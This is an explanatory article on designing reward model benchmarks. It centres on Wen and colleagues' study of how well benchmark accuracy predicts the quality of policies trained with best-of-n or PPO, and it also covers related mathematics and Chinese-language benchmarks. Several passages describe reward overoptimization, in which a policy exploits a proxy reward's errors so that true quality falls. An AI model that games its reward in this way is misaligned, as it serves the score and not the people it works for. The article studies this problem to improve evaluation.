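# Xueru Wen's recommendations for designing reward model benchmarks

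## Reward model benchmarks and how Wen tested them

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much a person would like the response. Language model developers use reward models because a training run produces far more responses than people could grade. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm adjusts a language model, called the policy, until its responses score well under the reward model. A poor reward model tends to produce a poor policy, so developers want to know how good a reward model is before training a policy with it. They use reward model benchmarks to estimate this without the expense of a training run.

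### From human choices to a score

Developers usually make a reward model out of a language model. They collect prompts with two responses each, ask people which response is better, swap the last layer of the language model for one that outputs a single number, and train the result to predict the choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give in this form:

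probability that people prefer A to B = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability is 73%. If they score the same, it is 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. A score of 3 from one reward model therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 3 from another.

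Two common ways to use a reward model are best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. PPO changes the weights in many small steps that make high-scoring responses more likely. These steps can add up to a large change in the policy, which researchers measure as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is zero when the new policy gives every response the same probability as the old one. Many training runs limit the change by subtracting a multiple of the divergence, called a KL penalty, from the reward.

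Either way, the optimisation targets an imperfect score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that true quality rises at first and later declines, even as the reward model's score keeps going up. They call this overoptimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Developers rate reward models with benchmarks such as RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in March 2024. Its four core sections hold 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. In the coding items, the chosen response is correct code and the rejected one has a bug. In some safety items, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful text. The reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores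 higher. The share of items it gets right is its pairwise accuracy, which would be 50% for random guessing. The best open model in the RewardBench paper's ranking, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on ordinary chat and 76.8 on a harder chat section full of trick questions.

Such a test takes minutes, whereas a full training run is expensive. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor benchmark, says that a good benchmark should predict how a reward model will perform in use and so save the cost of a training run. However, accuracy depends on the pairs used to measure it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during RLHF the reward model only scores the current policy's responses to prompts in the training set. A benchmark's prompts and responses may be quite different.

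*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts the performance of a language model trained with it. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. Xueru Wen, the first of its ten authors, is at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and did the work as an intern at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Mostly the same group later wrote *CHEEMS* (2025), a guide to building and evaluating Chinese reward models.

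### Ten reward models that take turns as the judge

To test whether accuracy predicts the quality of a policy, researchers need to know the true quality of the policy's responses. People can't judge millions of responses, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label the training data for smaller proxy reward models, then tracked the gold score while they optimised against a proxy. Researchers still use this method. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and train proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels.

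Wen and colleagues kept the idea but used ten reward models of the same size instead of a single large judge. They trained all ten and had each one serve in turn as the golden reward, the judge whose scores count as true, while the other nine served as proxies.

The training data came from eight public preference datasets. After removing duplicates, multi-turn conversations and overlong samples, the authors had 112,400 preference pairs and set aside 7,052 of them for validation. They made ten versions of the training set, each with a different share of the labels flipped at random, so that the worse response counted as the better one. The flips overlap by design, so a version with 5% of its labels flipped and one with 15% flipped differ on 10% of the labels. All ten reward models start from Llama-3-instruct-8B, an open model from Meta, so the labels are the only intended difference between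 them.

Pairing each of the ten judges with nine proxies gives 90 ordered pairs. For each pair, Wen and coauthors needed the proxy's accuracy and the quality of the policy optimised against it.

Accuracy here means how often the proxy orders a pair of responses the same way as the golden reward does. Wen and colleagues took the prompts and responses from RewardBench but did not use its human-verified labels.

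They again started from Llama-3-instruct-8B and optimised it against each of the ten reward models, once with best-of-n sampling and once with PPO, using the 2,733 unique prompts in RewardBench. For best-of-n sampling, they set n to 1,280, far more than most applications would use, which required about 35 million response scores across the ten reward models. For PPO, they set the KL penalty to zero, following Gao and colleagues, who had found that the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score attainable at a given KL distance. Without an explicit penalty restraining the policy, errors in the proxy are more likely to show.

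### The normalised drop ratio

The quality of the resulting policy also needs a common scale, because each golden reward has its own. Wen and colleagues use the normalised drop ratio (NDR). Let G stand for the average golden reward of a policy's responses:

NDR = (G after optimising against the proxy − G at the start) / (G after optimising against the golden reward − G at the start)

Suppose the initial policy averages 0 under the golden reward. Optimising against the golden reward raises the average to 2.0, and optimising against the proxy with identical settings raises it to 1.4. The NDR is 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.7, so optimising against the proxy achieved 70% of the gain from optimising against the golden reward. An NDR of 0 means that optimising against the proxy produced no gain, and a negative NDR means that it made the policy worse.

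The paper presents NDR as an estimate of "policy regret", which is confusing because regret is normally something to minimise, whereas a higher NDR is better. The authors first define regret in the usual sense, as the gap between the best achievable policy and the actual one, divided by the gap between the best and the worst. They dropped this definition because nobody can compute the best policy within a given KL distance. In the example, the share of the gain lost, which is closer to what most readers would call regret, is 0.3. When the authors report that accuracy is "positively related to policy regret", they mean that more accurate reward models give better policies.

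With best-of-n, NDR cannot exceed 1 as long as both reward models choose from the same candidates, because the golden reward model always picks the candidate with the highest golden reward. With PPO, NDR can exceed 1, because a training run can go unusually well or badly for reasons that have little to do with the reward model. Wen found more extreme NDR values under PPO.

### How well accuracy predicted the outcome

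The main measure in the paper is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. For a given golden reward, one ranking orders its nine proxies by accuracy and the other orders them by NDR. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and averages 0 if they are unrelated.

A second measure, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), suits a developer who uses a benchmark to pick a single reward model. For each golden reward, Wen and coauthors took the proxy with the highest accuracy and found its policy's rank by NDR. First place scores 1, second 1/2, third 1/3 and so on, and the MRR is the average of these scores. Choosing at random among nine policies would give about 0.31.

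| Optimisation method | Spearman correlation | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n (n = 1,280) | 0.753 | 0.633 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 0.610 | 0.517 |

In a ranking of nine, a Spearman correlation of 0.75 means that positions typically differ by a little under two places, and 0.61 means a little over two. Wen and colleagues call the correlation "weak" in the abstract, which understates the best-of-n figure. The phrase in their conference slides, "useful but limited", is fairer. The limits are visible in the individual pairs, where proxies with nearly the same accuracy led to policies with very different NDRs. This kind of benchmark can separate a good reward model from a bad one, but it is much less useful for choosing between two decent ones.

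According to Wen and coauthors, PPO is harder to predict than best-of-n because it is less local and less stable. Best-of-n can only choose among responses that the initial policy already produces. Each PPO step builds on the one before, so the policy can end up producing responses quite unlike anything in the test set.

The PPO figure is less reliable than its three decimals suggest, and small differences between PPO correlations in this paper deserve little weight. An appendix reports results for the same ten reward models under different KL penalties. The row for a penalty of zero should reproduce the main result, but it gives a Spearman correlation of 0.484, not 0.610, and the paper does not explain why. That difference of 0.13 is nearly as large as the gap between best-of-n and PPO. In the same appendix, a penalty of 0.05 raises the correlation to 0.669 but lowers the MRR from 0.516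 to 0.396, so whether accuracy became a better guide depends on the measure used.

The ninety pairs also provide less evidence than ninety independent pairs would, because they reuse the same ten reward models and ten policies per method. The ten reward models share a starting point and an architecture, and they differ through random label noise. Reward models in actual use differ in more systematic ways. For instance, Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between the length of a response and its reward.

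Wen and colleagues also tested two other sources of difference between reward models, both with best-of-n. In one test, they trained reward models of different sizes on the same data, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the other, they split the training data into ten parts and trained the first reward model on one part, the second on two parts, and so on up to all ten. Accuracy predicted NDR markedly less well among the reward models that differed in training data than among those that differed in size. Wen and colleagues suspect that the models trained on different amounts of data were too alike. When ten reward models agree on almost everything, their differences in accuracy are tiny and their ranking depends heavily on chance. A developer using a benchmark to choose from a shortlist of strong reward models probably faces much the same problem.

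### Why accuracy alone may not be enough

Wen and colleagues think that measurement noise, which a larger test set would remove, doesn't fully explain the scatter. Their argument starts from a simple case in which accuracy would be the only measure needed.

Suppose that the proxy's score is the golden reward plus random noise, that the noise is independent of the golden reward, and that both follow a normal distribution. Whoever picks the response with the highest proxy score then gets one that is partly good and partly lucky. The name for this is the regressional Goodhart effect, and Gao and colleagues worked out its size. On average, the share of the proxy reward that is real equals

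d = variance of the golden reward / (variance of the golden reward + variance of the noise)

If the golden reward has a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1, then d = 0.75, and a response that scores 4 points above average under the proxy is on average 3 points better in truth. (Wen and colleagues call d the "degree of overoptimization", another label that runs backwards, since a high d means that little has gone wrong.)

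More noise lowers both d and accuracy, so each value of d corresponds to exactly one accuracy. Wen and coauthors express accuracy as an integral, describe it as too complex to solve analytically, and plot the curve numerically. However, the integral does have a closed form. That formula and the figures computed from it here are not in the paper, but both follow from the paper's assumptions.

Take two responses to a prompt. The gap between their golden rewards and the gap between their proxy scores are both normal variables with mean zero, and the correlation between them is √d. The proxy orders the two responses correctly when both gaps have the same sign. A formula that Sheppard found in 1898, which SAS's *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities* explains, gives the probability that two such variables are both positive as 1/4 + arcsin(√d)/(2π). The probability that both are negative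 is the same. Adding the two gives

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π = 1 − arccos(√d)/π

The NDR for best-of-n follows from the same assumptions. For any n, choosing the candidate with the highest proxy score gives √d times the golden reward that choosing by golden reward would give.

| Accuracy | Share of proxy reward that is real (d) | NDR under best-of-n (√d) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
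| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In this idealised case, two reward models with the same accuracy would always give equally good policies, and a benchmark would only need to measure accuracy precisely. The curve is also steep in the middle, where going from 60% to 75% accuracy more than doubles the NDR, while the next 15 points add only a third.

When Wen and colleagues estimated d for their own pairs under best-of-n, some of the values lay well away from the predicted curve. They also tracked the golden reward as n grew. With the reward model trained on clean labels as the judge, the golden reward hardly fell for any proxy, as the noise model predicts. With the model trained on 15% flipped labels as the judge, it declined noticeably for nearly all of them. Independent normal noise cannot produce a decline. Gao and colleagues had made the same observation in 2022: if regressional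 Goodhart were the only effect, more proxy reward would always bring more golden reward, though by a smaller amount. A falling golden reward means either that the noise has a different distribution or that the proxy's errors depend on the response, so that optimisation selects for them.

Another result from the paper's appendix supports the same point more simply, though the authors make little use of it. If reward model A agrees with B on 80% of pairs, the accuracy is 80% whichever of them is the judge. Under the noise model, the NDR should therefore also stay the same when the two swap roles. The paper's table of NDRs shows no obvious symmetry of this kind, so the same accuracy on the same responses went with different NDRs.

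*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives theoretical support for this. It proves that no bound on the loss from imperfect selection can hold across all problems if it depends only on the pairwise error and a measure of how far apart two policies are. In an invented example, a reward model orders all responses perfectly except for one type of bad response, which makes up one in a thousand responses and gets the highest score. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so pairwise accuracy stays above 99.7%. But among 1,280 candidates, the chance that at least one is of the bad type is about 72%, and best-of-n selects a bad response whenever one is present.

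## What the synthetic experiments recommend

The correlations of 0.753 and 0.610 came from RewardBench's original pairs. Someone building a new benchmark has to decide which prompts to use, which responses to compare, how many responses each prompt gets and how to turn the comparisons into a score. Wen and colleagues tried alternatives for each of these choices while keeping the ten reward models and their policies fixed. The NDRs therefore stayed the same, so any change in how well the test set's ranking of the reward models matched the ranking by NDR came from these choices.

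The results depend partly on which responses are in the test set, so Wen and coauthors drew most kinds of test set 64 times and averaged the correlations. The ± figures below give the spread across those draws, presumably as a standard deviation. They don't reflect how much the NDRs might have varied with a different set of ten reward models or a second round of PPO training.

### Which responses to compare

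During training, a reward model scores only the current policy's responses, so it seems natural to test it on them. Wen and colleagues built each test set from the responses of one of four models, including Llama-3-8B, the model they had optimised.

| Source of the test responses | Spearman, best-of-n | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (the policy's own model) | 0.644 ± 0.038 | 0.648 ± 0.047 |
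| Mistral-7B | 0.680 ± 0.042 | 0.580 ± 0.037 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 ± 0.030 | 0.603 ± 0.039 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 ± 0.035 | 0.527 ± 0.036 |
| Original RewardBench pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The test set of the policy's own responses ranked last for best-of-n and first for PPO, but its PPO lead over the original pairs is smaller than the spread. Wen and coauthors conclude that sampling from the policy's model may not be necessary. If so, a public benchmark could serve developers who train quite different policies. But the Llama-3-8B responses come from the model before optimisation, so none of these test sets contains responses from later in PPO training, when a reward model's errors do the most damage.

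The quality of the responses had a clearer effect. Wen and colleagues generated many responses per prompt, sorted them by golden reward and divided the ranking into bins. They paired better responses from one bin with worse responses from a lower one, testing different combinations of bins. Accuracy was most predictive of best-of-n results when the pairs consisted of a middling response and a poor one, and of PPO results when they consisted of a very good response and a middling one.

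They attribute this difference to PPO optimising harder than best-of-n. PPO pushes the policy towards responses that the golden reward model ranks highly, so the proxy's agreement with the golden reward model matters most for good responses. Best-of-n changes the output less, so agreement on middling responses is more informative.

The PPO half of this explanation is plausible, but the best-of-n half is hard to reconcile with an n of 1,280. Under the noise model from the previous section, a proxy with 75% accuracy would pick a response about 2.3 standard deviations above the average in golden reward. That is roughly the top 1% of what the initial policy writes, so best-of-n would also end up among the very good responses. (The calculation is not in the paper.) Another possible reason is that pairs of middling and poor responses show whether a reward model can recognise a poor response. With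 1,280 candidates, a single overrated poor response is enough to spoil the choice. Wen and colleagues did not test either explanation.

The finding is difficult for benchmark designers to apply because the best pairs differ between the two optimisation methods, so no single set suits both. Sorting responses into bins also requires a trusted ranking of many responses per prompt. A golden reward model provides this ranking for free, but human annotators have to be paid for it.

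### Which prompts to use

The experiments so far used the same prompts to test the reward models and to optimise the policies. In practice a developer reads a benchmark score for one set of prompts and trains on another. To see how much this matters, Wen and colleagues split the prompts into RewardBench's categories and measured accuracy and NDR in each one separately. These are the Spearman correlations for best-of-n, with one row for each category of outcome:

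| Outcome (NDR) on | Chat accuracy | ChatHard accuracy | Code accuracy | Math accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.529 | 0.682 | 0.573 | 0.557 | 0.657 |
| ChatHard | 0.493 | 0.682 | 0.583 | 0.538 | 0.655 |
| Code | 0.504 | 0.634 | 0.717 | 0.456 | 0.646 |
| Math | 0.288 | 0.343 | 0.244 | 0.610 | 0.282 |
| Safety | 0.515 | 0.705 | 0.521 | 0.497 | 0.687 |

The case for matching benchmark prompts to the task is strongest in mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics prompts scores 0.610 as a predictor of the mathematics outcome, while accuracy on the other four categories scores between 0.244 and 0.343. Someone choosing a reward model for mathematics would learn little from a chat benchmark. The same pattern is weaker for code.

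A category's own accuracy isn't always the best predictor of its outcome. ChatHard accuracy predicts the outcome on ordinary chat prompts better than chat accuracy does, at 0.682 against 0.529, and it narrowly beats safety accuracy at predicting the safety outcome. Noise in chat accuracy may be part of the reason. Chat accuracy has the widest spread across draws in every row of the best-of-n results, up to ±0.121, and noise weakens correlations. If noise does contribute, a category needs enough prompts to give a stable score as well as prompts of the right kind.

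Under PPO the pattern mostly disappears. Mathematics accuracy predicts the mathematics outcome at only 0.145, the lowest figure in its row, and safety accuracy is the best predictor for every category except code. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO. Best-of-n chooses an answer for each prompt separately, so a reward model's mistakes on code cannot affect an answer about geometry. PPO adjusts one set of weights using all the prompts, so bad behavior learned on one type of prompt can spread to the others.

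In a second test, GPT-4o rewrote a growing share of the test prompts, either paraphrasing them or replacing them with new prompts of the same category. The best-of-n correlation held up fairly well under paraphrasing, but the PPO correlation fell steadily as the share of changed prompts grew.

Small differences in wording may not be the only reason for the PPO decline. In both versions of the instructions, GPT-4o was told to turn any safety-related prompt into "a new safe prompt". If it followed this literally, the harmful requests disappeared from the test set even when the rewriting was supposed to preserve the meaning. Safety accuracy was the best predictor of most PPO outcomes, so losing those prompts could explain part of the decline.

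### How many responses, and which metric

Wen and colleagues most clearly recommend including more than two responses per prompt. Five responses form ten pairs, and a reward model only has to score five texts to order all ten. All-pairs accuracy is the share of these pairs that the model orders correctly. Wen and colleagues compared it with several other ways of scoring a ranking of five responses.

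| Metric | Spearman, best-of-n | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two random responses | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| All-pairs accuracy, five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Xi correlation, five responses | 0.677 | 0.688 |

Xi generally did best. Expected calibration error showed no significant relationship with the outcome. It measures whether the gaps between a reward model's scores translate into the right probabilities under the Bradley–Terry formula. The lack of a relationship isn't surprising, because doubling every score changes the calibration error but not the order of the responses, so best-of-n would pick the same ones.

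The success of xi is stranger, because its inventor had a different job in mind. Chatterjee (2019), in *A New Coefficient of Correlation*, wanted a coefficient that reaches its maximum when one variable is a function of another, whatever the shape of the function. An ordinary correlation can miss a U-shaped relationship entirely, whereas xi picks it up. To apply it to reward models, sort the n responses to a prompt from worst to best by golden reward, write down the proxy's rank for each, and add up the jumps between neighbours:

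xi = 1 − 3 × (sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring ranks) / (n² − 1)

If the proxy agrees with the golden reward model, its ranks rise smoothly and the jumps are small. With five responses, n² − 1 is 24, so xi is 1 minus one eighth of the sum of the jumps. A perfect ranking of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has four jumps of 1, so its xi is 0.5. This is the maximum for five responses, and Chatterjee warns that the maximum is noticeably below 1 in small samples.

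The next table shows five possible rankings, where 5 is the best rank. The figures follow from the formulas and are not in the paper. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Proxy's ranks, from the truly worst response to the truly best | All-pairs accuracy | Kendall's tau | Xi | Response that the proxy picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (perfect) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Best |
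| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 (bottom two swapped) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.375 | Best |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 (second and third swapped) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.25 | Best |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 (top two swapped) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.375 | Second best |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (reversed) | 0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | Worst |

A reward model that swaps the two worst responses gets the same score on all three metrics as one that swaps the two best, though only the second makes best-of-n pick the wrong response. Of the five models, the one that swaps two responses near the middle gets the lowest Xi score, even though it also picks the best response.

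The last row shows a more serious defect. A reward model that gets every comparison backwards receives the same xi as a perfect one, because xi depends on how smoothly the ranks change and not on their direction. Dalitz, Arning and Goebbels (2023), in *A Simple Bias Reduction for Chatterjee's Correlation*, prove that at any sample size without ties, xi reaches its maximum only for ascending and descending order. They propose dividing xi by its maximum so that a perfect ranking scores 1, but a reversed ranking then also scores 1.

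Xi gives full marks to a completely reversed ranking, but this probably did little harm in Wen's experiment. All ten reward models learned from largely the same labels, and their accuracies were well above 50%, so complete reversals should have been uncommon. Published reward models can be consistently biased, for example towards longer responses. On a prompt where the best answer is the shortest, such a model could rank all five responses backwards and still get full marks from xi. All-pairs accuracy would give it zero, so it is the safer choice for a public benchmark even if xi did slightly better in this experiment.

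Neither metric takes into account where in the ranking an error falls. Wen and colleagues also tried some that do, including a "best-of-5" metric, which is the NDR of picking one response out of the five. It would distinguish the model that swaps the top two from the model that swaps the bottom two. But it needs golden scores rather than just an order, and human annotators seldom provide scores. It also ignores most of the ranking, which may be why xi still came out ahead overall.

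### What the extra responses cost

Five responses per prompt give more information than two, so Wen and colleagues first fixed the total number of responses in the test set to make the comparison fair. Adding responses per prompt then generally raised the correlation more than adding prompts did, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. They found the same benefit when they replaced the Llama policy with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

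The advantage comes from getting more pairs out of the same number of responses. A thousand responses make 500 pairs if each prompt has two, but 2,000 pairs if each of 200 prompts has five. Scoring them takes the same amount of computation in both cases. However, the comparison leaves out labelling, which is usually a benchmark's main expense.

In their second test, Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons that simulated annotators could make. For each comparison, they divided the gap between the two golden rewards by a constant β and used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the result into the probability that the annotator prefers the better response. With β set to 0.5, an annotator picks the better response 88% of the time when the golden rewards are one point apart, and 60% of the time when they are 0.2 apart. To rank several responses, they ran a sorting algorithm that used one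 simulated comparison at a time, and they counted each comparison equally toward the fixed total.

On these terms, the advantage of more responses was much smaller. It remained for best-of-n but shrank quickly as the budget grew, and it was not significant for PPO. Wen and colleagues' conference slides omit this limit and state that expanding responses beats adding prompts at a fixed budget.

One would expect the weaker result from counting the pairs. Sorting five responses efficiently takes about seven comparisons and yields ten ordered pairs, while using those comparisons on seven separate prompts yields seven. The advantage in pairs therefore falls from fourfold to about 1.4-fold, and the ten pairs overlap because they all come from the same five texts. A mistake in sorting can also affect several pairs, because one wrong comparison can put a response on the wrong side of several others.

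With real annotators, the best number of responses per prompt could be higher or lower than in the simulation. A person who has already read a long prompt and two responses can judge a third with fairly little extra effort, which favours more responses per prompt, but the simulation treats every comparison as requiring the same effort. On the other hand, β is an assumed value, and noisier annotators would make more sorting errors.

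### How large the gains are

Going from two random responses to five, scored by xi, raises the correlation by 0.042 for best-of-n and 0.046 for PPO. All-pairs accuracy accounts for about half of that. Averages over 64 draws are quite precise, so for these ten reward models the improvement is probably real. A benchmark designer, though, builds only one test set. Judging by the spreads, and assuming independent draws, a five-response test scored by xi would beat a two-response test about four times in five. (This estimate and the comparisons that follow are not in the paper.)

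Xi's lead over all-pairs accuracy is less certain. Without ties, Kendall's tau equals twice the all-pairs accuracy minus one, so the two metrics rank any set of reward models identically and should have the same correlation with NDR. In Wen's results, their correlations differ by 0.009 to 0.015. Wen and coauthors describe ties as rare, so this gap may indicate how much these averages vary for reasons unrelated to the metric. Xi's lead over all-pairs accuracy is hardly larger, at 0.021 for best-of-n and 0.017 for PPO.

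The paper reports two correlations for PPO without a KL penalty, 0.610 and 0.484. The unexplained gap between them is nearly three times the gain from five responses and xi. This doesn't cancel the gain, since all the metrics were tested on the same ten PPO policies and an unusually good or bad training run would affect them all. But another round of training could change the order of the metrics, and Wen and colleagues did not report doing one.

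For best-of-n, choosing the right two responses per prompt helped more than adding three random ones. The original RewardBench pairs reached 0.753, which is 0.118 above two random responses and higher than any of the metrics that use five, although Xi matches them at identifying the single best reward model (an MRR of 0.649 against 0.633). For PPO, five random responses beat the original pairs.

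## Tests with published reward models and best-of-n selection

Wen and colleagues also ran one test outside their synthetic setting. They compared open reward models' accuracy on RewardBench with the MT-Bench scores obtained by using each model to pick the best of 32 responses. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions, and a language model grades the answers. More accurate reward models tended to produce better MT-Bench scores, but scores varied among models of similar accuracy.

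This agrees with the main synthetic result. It doesn't test the advice on how to build a benchmark, because RewardBench's prompts, pairs and metric stayed the same.

### Sixteen designs for a mathematics benchmark

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 benchmark designs using 14 published reward models. It used mathematics because a program can check the final answer, so correctness can replace the golden reward. Nine of the reward models give one score to a whole response, and the other five are process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

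Their target was a measure of overoptimization. A policy wrote 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked its favourite from a growing number of candidates. Kim and colleagues plotted the share of correct picks against the square root of the KL divergence and fitted a curve of the form that Gao and colleagues had found. Let f be the fitted gain when the judge itself makes the picks, and g the gain when the reward model makes them:

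γ = area between f and g / area under f

A γ of 0 means that the reward model picks as well as the judge at every number of candidates, and a γ near 1 usually means that its picks bring no gain. As long as g stays below f, γ is the share of the achievable gain that the reward model loses, averaged over weak and strong optimisation. It is therefore roughly one minus an averaged NDR, though the paper does not mention this. With correctness as the judge and MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a mathematics model, as the policy, γ ranged from 0.42 for the best of the 14 reward models to 0.99 for the worst.

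Measuring γ takes over 500,000 model runs per reward model, so a benchmark that predicts it with much less computation would be useful. The next table shows how well eight of the designs predicted γ with this judge and policy. It gives r², the square of the ordinary correlation, which is 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for a perfect one. Under strict scoring, a reward model passes an item only if it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. Under average scoring, its score is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that it orders properly.

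| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Scoring | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Unaligned GPT-4 | One pair | 0.032 |
| Human-written | One from a random model | One pair | 0.252 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Unaligned GPT-4 | One pair | 0.179 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | One pair | 0.820 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled copies of one answer | Strict | 0.214 |
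| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | Strict | 0.915 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Average | 0.892 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Strict | 0.943 |

The first row uses the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, which pairs human solutions with wrong answers from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. Scores from this design have almost no predictive value. Human solutions skip steps and average 219 tokens, while the machine-written ones average 407, so a reward model can score well by reacting to length or style.

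A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored 95.1% on the RewardBench design, but when it picked the best of 64 solutions, only 26.2% of its picks were correct, the lowest result of all 14 models. After GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step, the OpenAssistant model's benchmark score fell to 20.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, scored just 66.4% on the RewardBench design, but 52.8% of its best-of-64 picks were correct.

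The failure seems hard to reconcile with the synthetic experiments, where RewardBench's original pairs did better for best-of-n than most of the alternatives. The labels probably explain much of the difference. In the synthetic experiments, the golden reward determined the labels, so if it favoured short answers, short answers counted as right, and the proxies probably shared much of that bias. Published reward models have less similar biases, and labels based on correctness don't favour any of those biases.

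### Variety, number and scoring

The rise in r² from 0.032 to 0.820 involves no extra responses. It comes from making the correct and incorrect answers similar in everything except correctness, and from drawing the incorrect ones from many models. When Kim and colleagues took the incorrect answers from a single model instead, r² ranged from 0.497 to 0.752 depending on the model. A second random draw from the whole pool gave 0.819, almost the same as the first. RewardBench's mixed-source pairs also did better than every single-model set in Wen's best-of-n results.

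Additional responses also help only if they are varied. RM-Bench, another reward model benchmark, takes one answer and produces a concise version, a detailed version and one with formatting. Three incorrect answers made this way gave an r² of 0.214, compared with 0.915 for three from different models. Restyled copies tend to repeat the same mistake, so a reward model that misses it in one copy will probably miss it in all three.

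The table shows less clearly how much additional responses help, because the r² for one pair is already high, at 0.820, and the table has only 14 reward models. A rough 95% interval for that figure is 0.52 to 0.94. Two process reward models for mathematics also stand well apart from the other twelve, and such outliers can make a correlation high by themselves. Without them, the r² drops to 0.66 for one pair and is 0.81 with three incorrect answers from random models, but it stays near 0.9 with three correct answers against three incorrect ones under either scoring rule. (These recalculations use the paper's published scores but are not in the paper.) Several varied responses therefore help most with the twelve ordinary reward models, which are harder to tell apart, and this supports Wen's main recommendation better than the headline figures do.

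Under strict scoring, a reward model passes an item only if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one. With three correct and three incorrect answers, random guessing passes 5% of items, and the best reward model passed only 39%. One incorrect answer scored too high is enough to fail an item, as it is in best-of-n selection. PPO learns from the scores of all the responses it samples, so a reward model that orders most pairs correctly still helps.

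The next table compares the two rules on the three-against-three design. The outcome is the share of the 500 problems that the policy solved, with best-of-64 selection or after PPO training. The paper gives the two PPO figures for MetaMATH-Mistral, and the others are derived from its tables of scores.

| Policy and method | r², strict scoring | r², average scoring |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMATH-Mistral, best-of-64 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
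| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, best-of-64 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| MetaMATH-Mistral, PPO | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PPO | 0.79 | 0.82 |

With both policies, strict scoring predicts best-of-n results better and average scoring predicts PPO results better. The PPO finding is less certain. Kim and colleagues could run PPO with only ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other. The MetaMATH-Mistral policies trained this way solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the problems, a difference of 21 problems out of 500. The standard error of each score is about two points, so much of the order among these policies could be chance, even though they were all tested on the same problems. Best-of-64 results ranged from 26.2% to 56.2%, a wide enough range to rank the reward models reliably.

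Across Kim and colleagues' designs, a higher correlation with γ generally came with a better prediction of PPO results, but the designs that tracked γ most closely predicted PPO somewhat worse. They therefore invoke Goodhart's law and advise using γ to check a benchmark without tuning the benchmark to it. Another, simpler reading is that they compute γ from best-of-n curves, so a benchmark tuned to γ is tuned to best-of-n. On either reading, the advice is sound for a public benchmark whose users will optimise in different ways.

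### Code and safety

Kim and colleagues tested whether the design also works for code and safety by building similar test sets, with three good and three bad responses per prompt and average scoring. They used nine reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For code, where correctness is checked with automatic tests, scores on their test set predicted the results of this selection better than scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench did.

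The safety result is weaker. The r² was not significant, although the Spearman correlation exceeded 0.6 and RM-Bench's correlation was strongly negative. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.6 or more in either direction occurs by chance nearly one time in ten. GPT-4o-mini was also used to judge both which responses in the test set were good and whether the policy had behaved well, so its biases may explain part of the agreement.

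### Human rankings of five responses

In mathematics and code, a program can label any number of responses at almost no cost, but most prompts need people to label the responses. Wen's group built a human-labeled benchmark in February 2025. CheemsBench, the evaluation half of *CHEEMS*, contains 2,492 Chinese prompts, 1,146 from public datasets and 1,346 from real users. Each prompt has five responses from a mix of open and proprietary models.

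Wen and colleagues split the ranking of five responses per prompt into five tasks, each a comparison of three neighbouring responses, and gave the tasks to different annotators. If the responses are arranged in a ring, the five tasks cover all ten pairs, and half of the pairs appear twice. The annotators can therefore contradict one another. For example, one may rank A above B, another B above C, and a third C above A.

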